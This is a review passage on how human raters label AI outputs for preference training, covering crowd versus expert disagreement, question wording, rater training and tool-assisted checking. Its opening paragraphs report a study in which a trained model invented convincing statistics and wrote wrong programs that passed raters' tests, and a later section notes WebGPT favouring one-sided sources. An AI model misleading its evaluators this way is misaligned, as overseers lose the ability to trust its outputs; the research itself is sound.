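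Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or used irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

The students could check programs more directly by testing them, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues based the training reward on tests of that kind. After training, some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests. A brief check can therefore become another surface cue if a model learns to pass it without solving the problem.

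The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the passages, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). For the passages, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which suggests that much of the evaluators' difficulty came from a lack of time. Wen and colleagues did not compare people of different abilities, so their results don't measure a gap between crowd raters and experts. They also used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

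### Trained and untrained readers

Prose has no correct answer to check, and training changes a reader's taste as well as their knowledge. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work.

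The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written. The first row is converted from the study's odds ratios (0.13 for the trained writers and 1.82 for the other readers). The second row gives the study's own estimates.

| Source of the AI passage | Trained writers | Other readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model given instructions and sample passages | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-4o further trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

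In the first condition, the other readers barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Even so, if each of the 19 such readers judging a pair had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage, a majority would choose it about three-quarters of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

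The trained writers tended to reject passages that detection software scored as machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. The other readers did not penalise such passages. Training the AI further on an author's books removed most of the telltale features, and the trained writers then slightly preferred the AI passages. This suggests they had been reacting to the writing rather than to a suspicion that AI wrote it.

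The other readers may not have known enough to recognise the clichés, or they may have noticed them and not minded. The groups also differed in other ways. The trained writers had written the human passages, probably shared some of the tastes taught on writing programmes, and earned $75 or more for ten comparisons, while the other readers earned about $15 an hour.

A second question in the study had a firmer standard, because readers saw a real passage by the author and chose the imitation that better captured its style. In the first condition, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations, while the other readers were almost evenly split. Since the other readers could compare the imitations with the original, it is more plausible here that they missed something, although how closely two styles match is still partly a matter of judgment.

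Legal and medical advice raises both kinds of question. Most patients cannot check whether two drugs are safe together, so a lay rater has to go by how the advice reads. But a patient may judge better than a doctor whether the advice is clear enough to follow. A lay rater could correctly choose the clearer of two replies without noticing that it is wrong about the drugs. Experts may also disagree about tone, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

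### Errors, tastes and unclear requests

We can sort these cases by the ten causes of disagreement, in four classes, that Zhang and colleagues identified in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
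| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The crowd is clearly wrong only when it prefers an answer because it missed an error. When a prompt asks a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer may describe the server while another shows a command line ready for input. Raters who disagree about these have read the request differently, and a database engineer wouldn't necessarily know better than they do what the user meant. An expert may even be worse at judging how complex an answer should be. One user had heard of Schrödinger's cat and wanted it explained,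 and a physicist might choose an explanation that a beginner couldn't follow.

Refusals are harder to classify. One prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one model refuses to suggest any. A vet can say what harms an animal, but whether a chatbot should answer is a policy question.

Length is often a matter of taste, as the table lists it, but raters can also use it as a substitute for checking. A reader who wants a short reply about gold and silver necklaces is not making a mistake. A rater who chooses a long medical answer because its length suggests care is judging something they haven't checked. One way to distinguish taste from a substitute for checking is to ask whether the rater would change the verdict after learning what the expert knows. Someone who chose the stress advice without noticing the ten cups of coffee probably would. A reader who enjoyed a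 story might still prefer it after a novelist pointed out the clichés.

The table probably understates the share of disagreements that involve factual errors. The researchers had to infer each rater's reasons from the answers, so if they missed a factual error, they might have attributed the disagreement to length or format. The table also covers only comparisons on which raters disagreed, so it omits cases where every rater overlooks the same error and chooses the more confident answer. To test the categories, three of the researchers independently classified 50 further comparisons from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

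No one has yet shown how much of the gap between crowd and expert labels comes from surface cues, and Jha leaves the cause open. MultiPref would allow a partial test because its raters recorded separate preferences for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, as *ResponseRank* describes. If crowd raters miss errors that experts catch, the two groups should differ at least as much on truthfulness as on helpfulness, after accounting for disagreement within each group.

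## How the wording and format of the question shape the answer

A rater's verdict also depends on elicitation, which is how a study asks for a judgment, including the wording, order, scale, time, pay and instructions. Survey researchers have studied its effects for about sixty years, mostly with questions about politics and policy. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reviews that research and applies it to the data used to train reward models.

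### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions, asked months apart. On many issues, many respondents' earlier and later answers were almost uncorrelated. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered anyway, giving what are known as non-attitudes. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results a great deal. Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that people who find a question demanding often satisfice, meaning they settle for the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one.

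Paul Slovic's work, which he summarised in 1995, concerns people who do care about the question but have no ranking ready, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In gambling experiments that Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. People also choose differently when a treatment's outcome is worded as a 90% survival rate than when it is worded as a 10% mortality rate.

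Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect a reward model differently. Suppose 40% of raters have no opinion about a pair of answers and choose at random, while the rest choose A 90% of the time. A then gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74% of the votes. Most votes still go to A, but the best-fitting difference between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05, so the model learns a smaller advantage for A. With constructed preferences, the wording can make every rater think of the same consideration and push them all in one direction. Two wordings then produce systematically different results, and collecting more labels won't remove the difference.

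### Rating the same answer twice

To find out how often this happens in data about AI, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Almost 1,400 crowd raters from Prolific each held about six conversations with language models. They rated every answer by placing a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see.

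Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts where one person's scores were at least 15 points apart, and found 136 out of 683 (20%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more, so those pairs don't test whether a person is consistent. An appendix to the paper uses the same similarity cut-off but reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%). The two counts must use different rules for which pairs qualify, and neither percentage shows how often people change their minds about the same answer.

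The 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, answer and model give a cleaner test. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs into four types.

| Type of response | Pairs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
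| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task. Ghafouri and colleagues think only genuine preferences should count as a training signal. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking more carefully when preferences are constructed, and fixing the questionnaire or screening raters to address artifacts.

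The 44 pairs show that large swings occur, but not how common they are, because the analysis left out identical pairs that people rated consistently. The split between types is also less informative than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues had reasoned that nobody could hold a stable preference about a greeting, so their coding rules made it very likely that all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk would be classed as non-attitudes. They take this result as evidence that the types are meaningful.

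The "Hello" ratings may also have depended on which other answers the rater saw. PRISM showed people up to four models' answers to an opening prompt at once, and the same greeting may look dull beside a warmer one and good beside a clumsy one. In that case the rater did have a preference, and the effect would do little harm to a preference label, which only records which of the answers on the screen the rater thought was better.

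Some of the pairs may have been rated on a single occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, and these could be identical. One pair in the analysis is a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, which probably came from the middle of a single conversation. Converse's interviews were months apart, but even PRISM ratings from separate conversations probably came from the same session, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's scores, because rating on a scale takes more thought than choosing between answers.

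### Asking for the same thing in different words

The rewording test uses harm ratings from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 Americans on Prolific to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Each person saw the prompts in a different random order.

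Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave them 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (36%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, while its partner asked for days of abuse with details of the injuries. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful, so those raters were responding to a real difference rather than being inconsistent.

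The other three pairs are more useful because the researchers judged that both versions asked for the same thing.

| Subject of the prompts | Average, version A | Average, version B | Raters more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

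The app and reactor prompts produced large swings about equally often. For the app, the individual changes nearly cancelled out, so a project that averaged many raters would have got almost the same score from either wording. For the reactor, version B scored 15 points lower on average, and adding more raters would not remove that difference.

The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Version A mentions ignoring alarms, while version B refers to maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what suppressing an automatic shutdown involves. One rater scored version A at 100 and version B at 0. A nuclear engineer might have recognised the same danger in both, so some apparent effects of wording may come from missing knowledge.

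Nobody rated the same prompt twice in *PluriHarms*, so some of the people whose ratings moved by more than 30 points might have shifted as much with the wording unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't be the main cause, because the raters had passed attention checks and rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. Their argument is reasonable, but clear-cut prompts also need less attention. A follow-up survey found further effects of wording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts.

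### Whether stricter raters are more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. They grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

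Raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than raters with high ratios, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that more permissive raters are also less stable.

The scale could produce this pattern by itself, because scores can't go above 100. Suppose five prompts in a theme deserve scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five mild prompts from elsewhere deserve 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater adds 30 points to each score and a lenient rater subtracts 30. Both stop at 0 and 100, and neither makes mistakes.

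| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores within the theme | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Scores for the mild prompts | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| Variance within the theme | 20 | 250 |
| Average variance of five random scores | 760 | 760 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The lenient rater appears more than ten times as inconsistent, although both raters applied a fixed rule. Dividing by each rater's own variance doesn't help here, because the strict rater's scores are squeezed together within the theme but not overall. *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, a paper on ecology, gives a correction for scales with fixed ends. It divides the variance by the mean's distance from each end, which for a scale from 0 to 100 is

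$$\delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(100 - \mu)}$$

In the example, this gives 20/(98 × 2) for the strict rater and 250/(50 × 50) for the lenient one, or about 0.10 for both.

The distortion would reverse in a theme with milder prompts than average, where lenient raters' scores would bunch at zero. Themes in *PluriHarms* probably lean towards harmful prompts, because the language models that assigned the themes could leave a prompt without one. Finding out how much of the −0.65 this explains would require recalculating the ratios with a correction.

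Another weakness, which does not depend on the ends of the scale, is that the ratio treats varied scores within a theme as inconsistency. Scores should vary, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Someone who scored every prompt about children 100 would have a perfect ratio of zero, while a child-protection lawyer who separated lawful questions from criminal ones would look inconsistent. A project that removed raters with high ratios might therefore lose those who made the finest distinctions.

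Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a lower figure. They repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the larger figure comes from. Li and colleagues had selected many borderline prompts, so drawing from even a random half of the raters would probably have changed some verdicts. Without a comparison to a random half, the effect of inconsistency itself is unclear.

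### Single ratings and paired choices

Developers usually ask people to choose between two answers rather than rate each one, partly because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 graduate students on a computer science course, who were neither crowd raters nor specialists in the subjects of the conversations. Two students judged each of 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data.

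Each student worked in both formats at different times. In one they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better answer or "no preference". Dsouza and Kovatchev then worked out which answer each student's separate ratings favoured, to compare the formats directly.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two students, separate ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
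| Two students, paired choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One student, ratings against choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

Paired choices led to the same verdict slightly more often than separate ratings did, but they also led to opposite winners more often, so they did not clearly improve agreement. The students were also not very consistent with themselves, picking the opposite winner on about one pair in eight when the format changed.

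Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure partly different things. Slovic's gambling experiments make that plausible, but Dsouza and Kovatchev's study can't establish it, because the students never repeated a task in the same format. Some of the 12% could come from students changing their minds or making mistakes, which people also do when the question stays the same.

The students chose "no preference" in 20% of the paired judgments. The scale Anthropic used for its early data had no such option, so raters had to pick a winner even when they saw no difference. A fine-grained scale can have a similar effect. If a developer turns slider scores into preference labels, a rater who thinks two answers are equally good may still create a winner by leaving the slider at 61 for one and 64 for the other.

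### How much of the gap this could explain

When crowd raters and experts answer the same question, a change in wording affects the gap between them only if it moves one group more than the other. For example, if a new wording made crowd raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose answer A and experts 5 points more likely, the gap would change by 10 points. Measuring this would require testing both groups with both wordings in one experiment, which none of these studies did.

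The wording of a question probably affects crowd raters more than experts on technical subjects. Someone who knows nothing about reactors has little to judge by except the words in the prompt, and may have no real opinion about which of two answers on reactor design is better. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having experts review harm ratings of this kind. A lack of real opinions alone would only make crowd labels noisier, but a shared reaction to the wording could make them contradict the experts' verdicts.

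Expertise does not always protect against these effects. The experts who scored business proposals for Lin and colleagues often changed their scores when they repeated the task, and professional philosophers' verdicts on moral cases can depend on the order in which they read the cases. Experts may have settled views about the facts in their field but still have to work out, when asked, what tone or level of detail they prefer in an answer.

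The experts in *SummEval* received more guidance than the crowd raters, which may also explain part of the gap between their ratings. But better wording can't give raters knowledge they lack.

### What labelling projects can borrow from surveys

The cheapest check is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before the repeat and preferably in a different session. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so someone who judges only 150 items would need to see 10–13% of them twice.

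Repeating 20 questions is enough to catch most raters who guess, but not to rank the others. When choosing between two answers, a guesser will match their own earlier verdict about half the time. A rater who repeats 80% of their verdicts in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 questions. Neither a high score nor agreement between raters shows that the labels are right. Giving experts the same repeated questions would show how much more crowd raters and experts disagree with each other than with their own earlier verdicts.

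Project teams can test wording at little extra cost by giving each version of a question to a random half of the raters and comparing the average ratings. Writing versions that mean the same thing is difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, but an insulting message could be harmful without being dangerous. They reject adding "complete" to a question about accuracy because that introduces a second criterion.

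If raters tend to pick the answer on the left and one model always appears there, their habit systematically favours that model. Randomising the order puts each model on the left about half the time, so the habit only adds noise. Dsouza and Kovatchev could also check for position bias by comparing their students' choices with the marks they gave when rating each answer separately. The students chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they also gave the first answers higher marks. The first answers were therefore probably better, and position was not the main reason for the difference.

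A "no preference" or "unsure" option means raters don't have to pick a winner when they see none, but tired raters can also use it to avoid judging. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tracking how often raters choose it without penalising them, since heavy use on one item may mean that the question is unclear. Keeping the two options separate may also help, because a project could then send an item to an expert when the rater couldn't judge the answers, but not when the rater checked both and found them equally good.

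None of these checks will detect raters who understand a criterion differently but apply it consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each will repeat their own verdicts when asked again. Survey researchers look for this with cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question and reached their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters, but only as part of their most expensive set of checks, which adds at least 50% to the cost of labelling. Jafari and colleagues learned through such interviews that two of their psychiatrists had understood the boundaries scale differently.

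## Training, screening and help with checking

Besides rewording questions, a developer can choose different raters, train the ones already hired or give them tools.

Training can teach raters the developer's rules for a good answer, such as how much brevity matters, and it can also teach them to check whether an answer is right. The difference matters most on questions that no crowd rater can check. If training persuades raters to ignore length on such a question, they have nothing else to go on, and their votes split about evenly. The reward model then learns no preference between the answers, which is better than learning to prefer the wrong one, but it still doesn't learn to prefer the right one.

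### Two summarisation projects at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, hired raters chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article, and the model trained on their choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did so 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They also preferred a post's first three sentences to a human-written summary 97% of the time.

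The researchers suspected that raters favored copied summaries as a shortcut, because copying is quick to spot and a copied sentence is rarely false. But the raters' instructions also gave them a good reason to favor these summaries, since they said to mark down information that wasn't in the text and did not mention copying. When the researchers checked a sample, the copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

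The researchers also measured agreement on a sample of questions from two tasks. In the sentiment task, raters chose the happiest of four continuations of a passage from a book.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Summaries of posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports 46% agreement between researchers and hired raters on summaries, and the kappa of 0.28 calculated earlier is based on that figure. The 46% seems to come from the wrong row, since the main text's figure for sentiment also matches the row for two hired raters. With 38% agreement, kappa is only 0.17.

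Comparing agreement within groups to agreement between them also works with four options. For summaries, agreement within groups averaged 53.5% across the two groups, while pairs of one researcher and one hired rater agreed 38% of the time. The figures involving researchers have margins of error of about five points, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. For sentiment, the gap is only six points, and hired raters matched the researchers slightly more often than they matched each other. The sentiment labels therefore look mostly noisy, while on summaries the hired raters shared a preference that the researchers did not.

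Quality control may have reinforced that preference. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, first taught the task to a few trusted people and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into the work given to freelancers and removed any freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted raters favoured copied text, this screening would have removed people who didn't.

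A year later, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers took over much of this work. They judged many pairs of summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired raters, then wrote instructions for the rest. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They continued to give feedback, held office hours and occasional video calls, and fired the weakest performers. Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

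In this project, researchers agreed with raters 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, but the choice was between two summaries instead of four. Corrected for chance, agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement between researchers hardly changed (0.48 and 0.46). If the summaries had simply become easier to judge, the researchers should also have agreed with each other more.

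Other things changed besides the closer supervision. The summaries came from larger models. The researchers left out forums that general readers wouldn't understand, and kept only posts whose human-written summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths. New instructions covered clarity and concision as well as accuracy. The researchers collected labels in large batches instead of continuously during training, which gave them time to catch poor work before a model learned from it. The 2020 agreement rate also leaves out pairs on which either person had no preference.

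Raters' preference for copied text also changed, at least for Reddit posts, where simple copying now scored poorly. For news articles, raters still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers checked these preferences and generally agreed with them, so some of what looked like a shortcut in 2019 may have been fair judgment.

The 2020 raters mainly learned the researchers' rules for judging summaries. The post was on the screen, so a careful reader could check a summary against it without special knowledge. The researchers defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, so a label could match their judgment without being correct in any wider sense.

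The results also don't separate the effect of training raters from the effect of selecting them. The researchers dismissed raters who disagreed with them too often, which raises the agreement rate even if nobody learns anything. The raters were also well educated, and about 85% of the 21 who answered a survey had a degree. Screening the raters further, by leaving out the labels of those with lower agreement rates, did not make the reward model more accurate.

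### Judging support instead of truth

A project can also ask raters an easier question. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web and quoting passages as evidence. Judging whether such answers are true often takes expertise, even with a search engine, so the raters instead judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or common knowledge.

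Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree. Each received a video and a detailed manual, then completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. Every rater who compared answers also judged about 100 pairs that the researchers had judged.

The manual required raters to judge how trustworthy each source an answer relied on was, then mark how well supported and how relevant each claim was. After doing this for both answers, raters compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. They were supposed to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer dealt with the main question. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, while the typical rater in Hosking and colleagues' study spent less than three minutes on a pair.

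Researchers and raters agreed 74% of the time, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. Both figures count half a match when only one person in the pair saw no difference. The similar rates give no sign of a bias that the raters shared and the researchers lacked, although a proper test would also need the rate between two researchers. How much the manual helped is hard to judge because, for most of the project, raters had to complete the detailed steps on only 10% of comparisons and could go straight to the overall verdict on the rest.

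A claim can have a source and still be false. Nakano and colleagues report that the trained model sometimes relied on poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, for example, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Raters were supposed to mark such sources down, but they saw only the passages the model had selected. Training on their judgments therefore rewards a model for finding convincing evidence, even if it is one-sided. Nakano and colleagues suggest that training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim could reduce this problem.

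Well-prepared raters also struggled when they had no sources to check against. Nakano and colleagues believed that their model invented fewer facts than the original GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

### Short lessons

Training has had less effect on tasks where the right answer does not depend on the researchers' preferences. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written a short story, news article or recipe. The workers had good records on the site, but Clark and colleagues discarded nearly a fifth of them for unusable or copied explanations. Without training, the remaining workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was GPT-3.

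Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training on new groups of workers, using GPT-3's texts:

- One group read advice to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- Another practised on three texts, and after each one saw the correct answer with an explanation.
- A third practised on three pairs of texts, one human and one machine-written, that began the same way.

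Accuracy rose to 55% at most. Only the practice on single texts produced a statistically significant improvement overall. The gain was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these was significant on its own.

The lessons changed how workers judged the texts, but what they learned seldom led them to the right answer. After seeing examples, workers paid more attention to content and accepted that a machine could have written a wider range of texts. Untrained workers had mentioned form, such as spelling or tone, nearly twice as often as content, and had cited the same features as evidence for opposite conclusions.

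This result doesn't rule out the possibility that longer training would help. Clark and colleagues wanted to keep the task short and cheap, so nobody practised on more than three texts or pairs, while OpenAI's summary raters received feedback throughout a project. The passages, at little more than 100 words, may also have contained few reliable clues. Testing experts on the same passages would have shown whether there were clues to learn.

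### Separating selection from training

Scholman, Pyatkin and colleagues (2022), in *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations*, came closer to separating the two. Prolific workers identified how neighbouring sentences were related, for example by cause or contrast. Applying the full classification of 36 types normally requires expert knowledge, so the workers used one of two simpler methods. They either inserted a suitable linking word or turned the sentences into a question and answer, and the researchers translated the result into one of the types. Two experts labelled the same texts, agreeing with a kappa of 0.78, and a third settled their differences to produce gold labels.

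In the first study, Scholman and colleagues neither selected nor trained the workers. In the second, they invited only those who matched more than 30% of the gold labels on a first text, then gave them two training sessions. Workers saw an explanation immediately after each wrong answer. The table shows the kappa between the workers' most common label and the gold label on the two texts that both studies used.

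| Text and method | No selection or training | Selection and training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza, linking words | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Influenza, questions | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Emotions, linking words | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Emotions, questions | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The improvement is large, but training may not have caused much of it. Scholman and colleagues reused the two recruitment texts after training, giving each to workers who had not seen it. With linking words, kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.56 on one text and rose from 0.55 to 0.58 on the other. With questions, it rose from 0.42 to 0.51 and from 0.54 to 0.67. Each text had about 20 items, so a few changed labels could produce differences this large.

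In a third study, the researchers selected workers without training them and got labels about as good as those from the trained workers. The procedure also gave workers a chance to learn from practice, so the study didn't test selection alone. None of the studies trained workers without selecting them first, so these results can't show whether training would have helped the people who failed the selection test.

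Training was also expensive, and many workers left. Of the 40 people who tried out for the linking-word method, 30 qualified, 18 finished training and 10 completed every task. Each trained worker cost about £10 before producing any usable labels, and some also received a £2 bonus. Those who stayed may have been unusually able or interested, so dropping out may have acted as a second round of selection.

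The trained workers had learned the rules well. On sentences the researchers wrote to have one clear relationship, the linking-word group's majority labels matched the gold labels perfectly, and the question group reached a kappa of 0.84. On real texts after training, kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.79. Scholman and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to the ambiguity of ordinary language. This is plausible, since the experts assigned more than one relationship to 39% of items in their final labels.

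### Hiring people with relevant experience

Researchers can also select raters for experience they already have. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes a move away from crowdsourcing sites as machine writing improved. It cites a 2021 study by Karpinska and colleagues as a case where telling human from machine text required expert evaluators such as English teachers. The survey doesn't recommend experts for everything, and cites work from 2020 in which crowd workers had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repetitive, but could judge other qualities if researchers interpreted the results carefully.

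*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) followed up work by Karpinska and colleagues. In the 2023 study, certified English teachers rated 200 stories by GPT-2 and then 200 by people, without knowing who had written them. Presenting the stories in separate blocks might have affected the scores, so three other teachers rated both kinds in random order. They also preferred the human stories, though their preference on grammar was not very clear.

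GPT-2's text is easy to tell from human writing by current standards, and Clark and colleagues' crowd workers could also recognise it slightly more often than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that experience still matters, since their trained writers rejected AI passages that other readers liked. But teachers and crowd workers differ in more than experience. The teachers who rated the stories in blocks earned at least $28 an hour, and people who correct essays for a living are used to reading closely.

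*RankGen* (2022), a study of models that rank possible continuations of a text, hired freelancers with experience of writing, teaching or editing English instead of Mechanical Turk workers, because of the quality problems that Karpinska and colleagues had reported. The freelancers read a passage of 200 to 250 words and chose which of two fragments continued it. The job advertisement offered $25 an hour and promised no long or complicated guidelines. The researchers relied on what the freelancers already knew about what makes a text coherent, whereas Nakano and colleagues had relied on a manual.

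It is harder to tell how far AI developers have since replaced general raters with specialists. Lambert reports that buyers must book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead, so they do want specialists, but the specialists may be working alongside general raters rather than replacing them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions data work platforms, but one platform can supply both kinds of rater, as Prolific did for MultiPref.

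### Search engines and model help

Developers can also help existing raters check answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three labelling procedures while building a preference dataset. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the comparison, including what the user probably wanted and how to choose between the answers. In the third, they followed a full set of rules and could use outside tools. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but could not leave the verdict to the model.

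Liu and colleagues started with an existing reward model, added labels from one of the three conditions, and measured the new model's average score on a set of benchmarks.

| Labels added | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With model-written notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| With full rules and tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same people worked in all three conditions but judged different comparisons in each. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets of comparisons had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could therefore be due to chance, and the notes improved on it by only 0.7 points. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

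The notes resemble a rulebook written separately for each comparison, while the tools let raters check things they might not have known. The results fit the idea that checking matters more, but the third condition also had stricter rules and probably took longer, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues measured success by benchmark scores, some of which depend on questions with known answers, and did not measure whether the raters' verdicts moved closer to those of experts.

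The raters could have achieved this gain by copying a language model's opinion, but another experiment by Liu and colleagues makes this less likely. When language models selected the data without human help, the reward model improved by only 0.1 points. The control is imperfect because the raters may have used better models than the ones that worked alone.

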